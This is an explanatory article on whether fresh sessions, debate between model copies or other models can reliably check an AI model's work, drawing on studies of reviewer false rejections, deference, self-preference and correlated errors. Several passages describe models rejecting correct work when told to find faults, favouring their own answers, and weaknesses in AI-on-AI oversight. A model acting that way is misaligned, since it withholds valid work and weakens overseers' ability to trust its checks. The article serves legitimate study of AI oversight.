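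A better design also gives the reviewer unaltered work. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent research papers and had the reviewing systems read clean copies too. A panel of models, helped by computer checks of the mathematics and numbers, judged the objections to the clean copies. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, which shows that AI systems can review papers without making many false reports. The study doesn't test whether separating author from reviewer helps, because the systems reviewed other people's papers.

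### A fresh reviewer that is too harsh

A fresh session of the same model can wrongly reject correct solutions, an error that loyalty to its own work would not explain. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on 100 olympiad maths problems, of which it solved 52. The same model then received each problem and solution in a fresh session and accepted or rejected the solution. It rejected 41 of the 48 wrong solutions, but also 18 of the 52 correct ones.

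The model then had one chance to revise each rejected solution. Its score rose from 52 to 58, which is not a significant gain. The false rejections did little damage only because the model usually ignored them. It kept its correct answer in 15 of the 18 cases and replaced it with a wrong one in the other three.

The reviewer saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, which may have contributed to its wrong rejections. But a reviewer from another model family read the same shortened solutions and wrongly rejected only one, so the truncation can't fully explain the errors. Using a fresh session may remove self-attribution bias, but the model may still judge solutions poorly.

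How much a harsh reviewer matters depends on the quality of the work. If a share w of the work is wrong, and the reviewer rejects a share r of wrong work and a share f of correct work, then

share of rejections that are justified = wr / [wr + (1 − w)f]

In Tanveer's test, 48% of the solutions were wrong. The reviewer rejected 85% of the wrong solutions and 35% of the correct ones, so about 69% of its rejections were justified. If only a tenth of the solutions had been wrong, the same rejection rates would have brought that figure down to 21%. The same reviewer therefore becomes less useful as the author makes fewer mistakes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), which describes automated checks on an educational product, reports that once real failures are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate produces more alarms than staff can usefully review.

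### What to show the reviewer

In Song's first study, fresh reviewers did slightly worse when they also saw the original request (23.8% against 28.6%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Song later repeated the comparison with three other models. Withholding the request changed F1 by −0.2 points for GPT-5.4, +2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Flash gain drops to 0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. These differences are too small and uncertain to justify hiding the request.

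Testing with planted errors also favours hiding the earlier conversation from the reviewer, because a reviewer can spot many of these errors, such as a contradiction between two paragraphs, from the work alone. But it needs to know what the user asked for to notice that a program runs perfectly but does something else. Similarly, if the owner of a bicycle-repair business can borrow enough for only one van, a plan for two may look sound to a reviewer who doesn't know the limit.

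Other background can reduce false reports. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 raised many false alarms when it saw only the changed lines of code. When it could also see the rest of the code and run it, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Tools also helped with the research papers that Zubeldia and colleagues used. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the planted numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it could only read, and 91% under much the same instructions when it could also run calculations and look things up.

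The author's reasoning is different, because it can carry over the assumptions that the review is supposed to question. Anthropic, in its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, describes a fresh reviewer that sees the change and the criteria for judging it, but not the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* similarly recommends asking for a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier discussion. (A subagent is a separate session that an agent starts for one task.)

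This advice is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it by giving fresh reviewers the same work with and without the original reasoning. The nearest evidence comes from Song, who in one condition showed reviewers answers to their questions. In a pilot, some reviewers began criticising the answers instead of the work, and three of one reviewer's four new findings were about the answers. Telling reviewers to treat the answers only as background reduced false reports only from 11.4 to 10.5 per piece. In the main experiment, the answers made no significant difference to F1. However, the answers came from a session that had never seen the original conversation, so they were explanations written afterwards, not the reasoning that produced the work.

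The owner could give the fresh session the business plan and the facts, restated in the owner's own words, but leave out the model's earlier argument for the second van. If the fresh session objects to the van, the owner can then show it the argument and see whether that answers the objection.

### Asking for faults

Users often try to counter a model's leniency by telling it to find fault with the work. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that fixing all of them leads to needless complexity.

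Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured a milder form of this. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. One prompt asked only whether the program met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The more demanding prompts led models to reject more correct programs. On one set of tasks, GPT-4o's wrong rejections rose from 184 to 451, while the number of faulty programs it accepted fell from 19 to zero.

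The fullest prompt asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o hadn't yet written an explanation that could have pushed it toward rejection. The request for a fix may have been enough to cause rejections, perhaps because it implied that something was wrong. A stricter prompt of this kind mostly makes the model quicker to reject work, not necessarily better at telling good work from bad.

More detailed instructions don't always have this effect. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report with a 978-line prompt that explained what to check. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of the planted errors with the long prompt, up from 37% with the short one, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 5.2%. GPT-5.5 found about as many errors with either prompt, but the long one lowered its false-positive rate from 8.7% to 3.4%. On machine-learning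 papers, the long prompt raised the false-positive rate for models from all three companies.

The owner therefore learns little from the mere fact that a fresh session lists objections to the bicycle-repair plan. The owner could give the same prompt to another fresh session with a rival plan, such as keeping one van for another year. If both plans attract ten objections of similar weight, the number reflects the prompt. An objection matters if it points to something specific, such as the forecast's reliance on one employee in eight using the service, and if that would change the decision.

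Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes similar filters in its automated reviewer. Several agents look for different kinds of bug, and a separate step checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves. Developers can require the reviewer to cite the line that supports its claim. They can also tell it to report only important problems after the first review, so that a small fix doesn't lead to repeated rounds of minor complaints.

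### Separate reviewers in practice

The laboratories' experience supports separating the work from its evaluation, though it comes from building products rather than from controlled experiments. In a post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Giving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, but that agent was still lenient at first. It would find real problems, dismiss them as minor and approve the work. Making it strict enough took several rounds of comparing its judgments with an engineer's and rewriting its instructions.

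That is compatible with the warning about reviewers that find too many faults, because the tasks differ. A model asked to list gaps can satisfy the request with trivial ones, while a model asked to decide whether work passes can find a serious gap and excuse it. A user needs to ask for both the problems and their consequences, and shouldn't treat the verdict as a substitute for the list.

The post compares a video-game editor built by one agent with another built by a system with a separate planner and evaluator. The first editor produced a game that didn't respond to the controls, while the game from the second worked. But the larger system cost more than 20 times as much, and its evaluator could click through the running program as a user would, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from using a separate session. When a stronger Claude model arrived, Anthropic found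 the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

OpenAI's code reviewer is the same underlying model as the author, but OpenAI trains it specifically to review code. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let it miss some bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. It comments on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent writes entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a further change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These rates are only a rough guide to accuracy, because a developer may change code to satisfy a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one, and they don't count the bugs it missed.

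## Debate between copies of one model

A reviewer in a fresh session states its objections once, and the author never answers them. In a debate, copies of a model respond to each other. Researchers use "debate" for two designs that treat an earlier position in opposite ways.

In the form of debate that Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote decides the final answer. Liang and colleagues soon added a variant in which one agent argues against another and a judge chooses, but the aim was still a better joint answer. The copies are supposed to change their answers when another copy has a better argument.

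In the second design, two copies argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Each copy is meant to defend its side, so any correction has to come from the judge. Khan and colleagues showed in 2024 that such debates can help a weaker judge when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see.

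### Debate against a simple vote

Debate between copies produces several answers, which are often better than one even without discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) therefore compared debate with a majority vote on the copies' first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
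| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting's lead over debate with Qwen comes entirely from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six sets, both methods average about 73%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is excluded. Longer debates didn't help either model, and Qwen's average in this form of debate fell to 70.5% after five rounds.

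To explain these results, Choi and colleagues treat each copy as if it kept a tally for every possible answer and added one whenever it read that answer. Suppose a copy's tally is 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 70% of the time. It then reads one answer from an identical copy. With probability 0.7 the tally becomes 8 to 3, and with probability 0.3 it becomes 7 to 4. The average chance of a correct answer is then

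0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.70

which is exactly where it started. A vote does better. If five copies were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time.

The calculation assumes that a copy counts the answers it reads and ignores the arguments for them, so it can't rule out a benefit from good arguments. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found some benefit in small models. In teams of copies of one model, discussion overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities, and useful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones. But three copies debating for three rounds did no better than a vote on nine independent answers, which takes about as much computation. On common-sense questions, the vote was 2.3 points better. Almost all the benefit from debate came from the first exchange.

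Debate also spreads mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small Qwen model judged whether answers were right. When they disagreed at first, debate led the correct copy to switch to the wrong verdict in 35% to 40% of cases, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

### Who gives way

When copies of one model debate, each copy usually knows which answer is its own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether that knowledge matters by removing the labels that showed whose answer was whose. Five copies of a model answered a question. Each copy then saw its own response next to one other copy's and answered again.

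They looked only at cases in which the two responses disagreed. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the copy adopts its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. Identity bias is the change in the gap between them that the labels produce:

identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy) with labels − (conformity − obstinacy) without labels

A positive value means that the labels push the model towards its peer, and a negative value means that they push it towards itself.

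| Model and questions | Labels | Conformity | Obstinacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | Shown | 0.800 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | Hidden | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | Shown | 0.233 | 0.535 | −0.302 |
| Mistral-7B, school maths | Hidden | 0.302 | 0.459 | −0.157 |

Mistral's behaviour on maths fits a commitment effect, because it kept its own answer more often when it could tell which answer was its own. Qwen did the reverse, keeping its answer in 19% of cases when it knew the answer was its own and 49% when it didn't. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and test, the model kept its answer less often when it knew the answer was its own.

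In the latitude test, by contrast, Gemma gave extra weight to its own answer but not to another model's. The difference may arise because a debate prompt shows the model a competing response and asks for a revision, which could suggest that the first answer was wrong. The escalation between paired o4-mini agents may reflect similar deference.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which agents defer to one another and still disagree. Asked what someone having fun feels, two agents chose "pleasure" and a third chose "laughter". After reading one another's answers, the first two switched to "laughter" and the third switched to "pleasure". The majority answer had reversed, although no agent had contributed a new fact.

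A model that chose between the two answers at random would also have a gap close to zero, so a small gap doesn't by itself show good judgment. But hiding the labels did improve Qwen's choices on the medical questions. Qwen switched from a right answer to a wrong one 64.3% less often, and from a wrong answer to a right one only 14.9% less often.

### The Martingale Score

Counting changed answers works poorly for questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a business plan is sound. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't need an agreed answer.

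A rational belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected change must be zero, though new evidence can still move it a long way. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely but expects to say 80% after an hour's further thought should therefore say 80% now. This property lets He and colleagues test whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will move. Choi and colleagues use "martingale" for something else, the flat average accuracy in their tally model.

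They collect a model's beliefs on many questions before and after it reasons, as probabilities from 0 to 1, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the starting belief, Δb is the change in belief, β₀ is a constant and ε is the error term. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, β₁. A positive score means higher starting beliefs tend to rise relative to lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

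| Question | Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.83 | +0.03 |

In this invented example, each rise of 0.20 in the starting belief adds 0.02 to the change in belief, so the score is 0.1. The published scores measure a single step of reasoning, and small effects can build up over several steps. If every step pushed beliefs away from 50% at this rate, a belief of 60% would reach 66% after five steps.

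A positive score can have causes other than entrenchment. A model whose first estimates are too cautious should move them away from 50%, which would also produce a positive score. A score of zero doesn't guarantee rationality, because a model that raised every estimate by ten points would also score zero. He and colleagues offer some evidence that the score measures a fault. In forecasting, models made worse predictions in the set-ups where their scores were further from zero. They found no such link when models judged academic papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

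### What the score shows about debate

He and colleagues tested six models on three tasks: forecasting events, judging opinions from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned alone or debated copies of themselves that took the opposite side. GPT-4o read the text and estimated the belief it expressed. The next table gives the scores without special instructions. An asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

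| Model | Forecasting, alone | Forecasting, debate | Opinions, alone | Opinions, debate | Papers, alone | Papers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.044 | 0.067* | 0.094 | 0.073* | 0.189* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.056 | 0.050* | 0.085 | 0.068* | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | −0.093 | 0.116* | 0.074 | 0.103* | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | −0.020 | 0.121* | 0.097 | 0.101* | 0.088 |
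| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.008 | 0.142* | 0.090 | 0.089* | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.010 | 0.104* | 0.110* | 0.082* | 0.175* |

The researchers also ran every test in two more versions, one telling the models to think critically and one telling them to stick to their first view. Across all three versions, the average score in forecasting was 0.04 when models reasoned alone and −0.01 when they debated. On opinions, it was 0.10 alone and 0.07 in debate. On papers, it was higher in debate, at 0.14, than alone, at 0.06.

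In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores was significant, but this doesn't show that debate removes entrenchment, because debate scores are much noisier than scores from solitary reasoning. On opinions, for example, GPT-4o's score of 0.067 when reasoning alone was significant, but its higher score of 0.094 in debate was not. A turn in a debate may also contain more argument than a step of solitary reasoning, which would make the two kinds of score hard to compare. The safest reading is that opposition from a copy doesn't reliably prevent entrenchment, and that it may have increased entrenchment on papers.

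Telling models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. The experiment never attributed the starting belief to someone else, so the score does not separate a commitment effect from a content effect.

### Current models on survey questions

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) studied committees of newer models discussing 50 survey questions about politics and society. Some committees consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra. Others mixed three GPT-5.6 models, or combined Terra with the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Members ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, and mixed committees were about as stable as committees of copies.

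Much of this stability probably comes from agreement between members. When two copies of Terra had no instruction about tone, they reported strong agreement with each other in 87.3% of replies, so they had little to reconsider. An instruction to stress-test positions cut strong agreement to 16.7%, but mostly replaced it with milder agreement. Across the three kinds of two-member committee, members changed their option in only 4% to 5% of turns.

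In turns that followed some disagreement, copies of Terra switched options roughly a fifth of the time and members of mixed committees about a tenth of the time, according to Qian's counts. Nearly all of Terra's switches came when it said it strongly agreed with the objection. Current models can therefore still concede to a copy, but they rarely switch options while they still disagree.

To see whether more opposition would help, Qian secretly told one member of a mixed pair to oppose its partner. The partner changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original discussions. Forced opposition weakened Qwen's endorsement of its earlier explanation from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale, but Qwen conceded only part of the argument and kept its conclusion.

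One of Qian's side measurements resembles the boost in confidence from a visible answer. Before the discussion, Qwen gave an average probability of 45.9% to the option it would choose. Once the context included its stated answer, the probability was 93.0%. Qian turned reasoning off for both measurements, but Qwen had reasoned privately before stating its answer, and the later context also included the other member's answer. Some of the rise could be a sensible response to that extra information.

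### Teams of different models

Different models might raise objections that copies of one model would never raise. Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine sets of questions with four models. Compared with a single model told to reason step by step, no method did significantly better in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. They then used either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B to write each agent's replies, picking one at random for each reply. They report that this improved the average score of every method they tried it on, by 2.7% to 8.2%.

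Those gains are relative to the average of the two single-model versions. Someone deciding whether to add Llama would compare the mixed team with the better of the two, which used only GPT-4o-mini.

| Debate method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama 3.1 70B only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
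| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

By that standard, mixing raised the scores of three methods by 0.3 to 2.4 points and lowered the fourth's by 1.7. A single GPT-4o-mini reasoning step by step averaged 77.0 on the same questions, slightly above the best mixed team. The comparison is a little unfair to that team because its prompts lacked the instruction to reason step by step. Zhang and colleagues found that adding this instruction helped.

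In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), however, teams of different small models usually scored between the best and worst teams made up of copies of one model. Yet in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, about 21 percentage points more than teams of copies. These findings are compatible because a weaker model can raise a useful objection on one question and argue persuasively for a wrong answer on another.

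### Copies on opposite sides

Researchers don't expect a copy to concede when they have assigned it a side, but it could still report a lower chance of winning when it is losing. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated public policy over three rounds and privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%.

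| Opponent | After the first speech | After the last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy of itself, after being told the odds were exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The debaters gave their first estimate before reading anything from their opponents. Reading the other side's case should have lowered such high confidence, but their confidence rose. In 35% of the debates between copies, both debaters finished with confidence above 75%.

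This looks like the essay experiment with an opponent added, since a model argues for an assigned side and then favours it. However, the rise may not be a commitment effect. Prasad and Nguyen didn't ask a fresh copy to read the same transcript and estimate the same debater's chances, so the rise could come from the words of the speeches or from playing a confident debater. The estimates are also about who will win, and a model could expect to win while thinking its side is wrong. Whatever the cause, a debater's own verdict on the debate is unreliable.

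In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the technology. Reading a debate raised the share of judges who chose the right claim from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one claim and answered the judge's questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

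*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary chat resembles this second arrangement, because one model argues for an answer and a person decides whether to accept it. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage over an ordinary chat, because the experimenters assigned the lone advocate the false claim half the time, and a chatbot would usually be wrong less often. Still, the owner of the bicycle-repair business has heard only the case for the second van.

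Model judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also wrote a false belief into the judges' instructions. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A debate may therefore reinforce a position the judge already holds.

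Adding more copies as judges brings back the problem of deference. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had read, a copy in the minority changed its verdict 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a copy in the majority. When they had to reach a consensus, the minority gave way in 53.8% of cases. Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve the accuracy of panels of seven copies. The mixed panels also had varied personas in their instructions, so the improvement may not come only from mixing models.

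### A critic that is free to agree

Neither debater in these experiments could say that the other was right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that restriction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of a model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. A second copy acted as critic and decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

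In three of five pairings, the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, was higher when it heard both the author and the critic than when it heard only the author. The gain was 15.7 points with Claude Opus 4.6 as author and critic and Opus 4.5 as judge. In the three pairings that improved, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with the critic than without it, and rejected correct ones about as often.

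In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution themselves much less often after seeing a critic's response, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it has more knowledge than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. With only five pairings, they can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability.

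Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, which suggests that a debate works mainly by giving the judge a second, independent assessment. Further rounds require more computation and, in Prasad and Nguyen's debates, made both sides more confident.

A copy therefore counteracts commitment best when it reviews the work without an assigned side, raises points that someone else can check, and leaves the decision to that person. Assigning it the opposite side can still bring out arguments that the first copy omitted, but then it too is committed and will keep objecting however good the plan is. Letting the copies decide between themselves is even riskier, because they may agree out of deference.

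Combining critique with some argument may suit a judge who can't easily check the points unaided. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models that worked through their disagreements together helped the weakest judge more than models that debated as adversaries, by 6.3% on average. Stronger judges did slightly better with adversarial debate.

The owner of the bicycle-repair business could ask in a fresh session whether the second van is a good idea and what evidence would change the answer. If the reply is that the figure of one employee in eight is too high, the owner can ask the three nearby firms how many of their staff cycle to work, since two more rounds of debate between copies would not provide that number.

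## Whether a second copy of the model is an independent check

A copy that reviews a model's plan in a fresh session doesn't see the conversation in which the model wrote it, but the copy had the same training. If the model made an error because of something it learned in training, the copy learned the same thing. The value of the copy's approval therefore depends on how often it misses the model's errors.

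### What independence requires

A reviewer is independent of the author if its chance of missing an error is the same whether or not the author made that error:

P(reviewer misses it | author made it) = P(reviewer misses it)

Two reviewers are independent of each other if the chance that both miss an error is the product of their separate miss rates, m₁ and m₂:

P(both miss it) = m₁ × m₂

Two independent reviewers who each miss 30% of errors together miss only 9%. If the second reviewer always misses the same errors as the first, together they still miss 30%.

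A fresh session starts without the context of the earlier conversation, but its knowledge is not independent because it runs on the same trained parameters. If training makes the model treat one employee in eight as a normal take-up rate for a workplace service, it will do so in every new session.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song compared which errors different reviews found. On average, two fresh Claude sessions shared 52.2% of the errors that either one found. A fresh session and a review in the original conversation shared 59.9%. Song didn't test this difference, but it gives no sign that changing the context changed which errors Claude noticed.

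### How much a second review should add

The repeated reviews in *More Rounds, More Noise* allow a direct calculation. In the version where the second reviewer saw only the work, Song reports that the first review found an average of 2.67 of the five planted errors, leaving 2.33. An equally able, independent reviewer should find the same share of those:

2.33 × (2.67 / 5) = 1.24

The second review added 0.43. Together the two reviews missed 38% of the errors, whereas independent reviews would have missed 0.466², or 22%.

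Error correlation puts this on a scale from 0, for independent reviewers, to 1, for reviewers who always miss the same errors. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m, it is

φ = [P(both miss) − m²] / [m(1 − m)]

Here that gives (0.38 − 0.217) / 0.249, or about 0.65. The figure is rough because it comes from a single run on 30 pieces of work.

The cause could be a blind spot that both sessions share because they are the same model, or it could be that some errors are hard for any reviewer. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and every reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each reviewer then finds half of all errors. Two reviewers with nothing in common would both miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41% instead of the 25% that the product rule predicts. Differences in difficulty could therefore produce a result like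 Song's without any shared blind spot.

An experimenter could separate the two causes by giving the same errors to a different reviewer of equal ability. The new reviewer should add about as little as the copy did if the errors are hard, but more if the copy has blind spots. Different language models may also share blind spots, so a full test needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from language models, such as how often people miss each error.

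Song came close to this test by giving the 150 planted errors to GPT-5.4. In the first run, one Claude review found 56 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, compared with 64 for two Claude reviews. The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because Claude has a blind spot, since one GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews together. On the 145 errors for which the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference.

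Claude and GPT-5.4 weren't independent of each other either. Both missed 65 errors, when their separate miss rates predict about 54.

Planted errors also leave out the mistakes a copy should be worst at catching, those Claude makes because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Claude planted the errors itself, so it knew enough to identify each one as wrong. But a copy can catch many real mistakes too. In Tanveer's test, the small Gemini model caught most of its own wrong solutions.

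### Errors that different models share

A reviewer model from another company may share the first model's blind spots, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised agreement by two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for shared developers.

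This measure uses only questions that both models got wrong, so it shows how similar their mistakes are, not how often both fail. Some of the wrong options may also tempt people. The agreement still matters for review, because a judge that would have given the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, often by more when both models came from the same company.

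Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an existing measure called error consistency. It compares how often two models are both right or both wrong (c_obs) with how often that would happen by chance given their accuracy (c_exp):

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed rate is 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that models give to each option.

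A study of 130 models compared only models from different developers and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The link between similarity and marks remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

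Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used human answers to measure difficulty. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. With k judges and an average error correlation of φ̄, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ̄]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for simulated judges that made the same kinds of error independently. Grouping items by how much people disagreed about them explained only 6.8% of this gap, and a finer grouping explained 13.5%.

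This is the best evidence here that difficulty isn't the main cause, at least if the items people disagree about are also the ones that are hard for models. But some of the shared "errors" may be differences in convention. When all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", so the models may use a different threshold for that label than most people do.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges were each wrong on 8% of items, both would be wrong on 0.64% of them. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5%, so when one was wrong, the other would also be wrong about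 60% of the time instead of 8%.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the average correlation between leading models barely changed (0.465 before and 0.467 after). But they measured difficulty by how weaker models performed, which may not capture what is hard for strong ones.

The causes of correlated errors remain uncertain. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found such errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The possible explanations it lists include overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions and shared training, but its data can't distinguish between them.

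These studies mostly compare different models, and two copies of one model should be at least as alike as two different models. The closest evidence comes from two Qwen judges that Hossain and colleagues trained identically except for the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

### Preference for familiar text

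A copy might also overlook an error because it favours the way the work is written. An early study of self-preference, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. This suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer an explanation of self-preference that doesn't require a model to recognize its own writing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it tends to be low for the model's own writing. They found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the judging model had written it. This preference can persist in a new session because the same parameters make the same phrasing predictable. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that self-preference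 is also influenced by writing style and the later stages of a judge's training, neither of which changes in a new session.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own maths solution and only one of the two solutions was correct, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

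Both figures can be true because the model was rarely wrong. The 86% matters more to someone who wants a reviewer, since a review can only correct work that contains a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that judges made this error less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

The 86% may have little to do with who wrote the solution. A model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a correct solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges favoured the substitute almost as often. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline, and the conclusion held when the substitute gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Some real self-preference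 remained, especially in larger Qwen models.

This suggests that the judges are mostly not showing favouritism, but it also makes a copy less reliable as a check, because the copy may lack the knowledge it needs to see the mistake. Hiding the author's name or rewording the text might reduce favouritism, but neither would supply that knowledge.

### What each kind of check changes

| Check | Source of dependence it removes | What can remain |
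|---|---|---|
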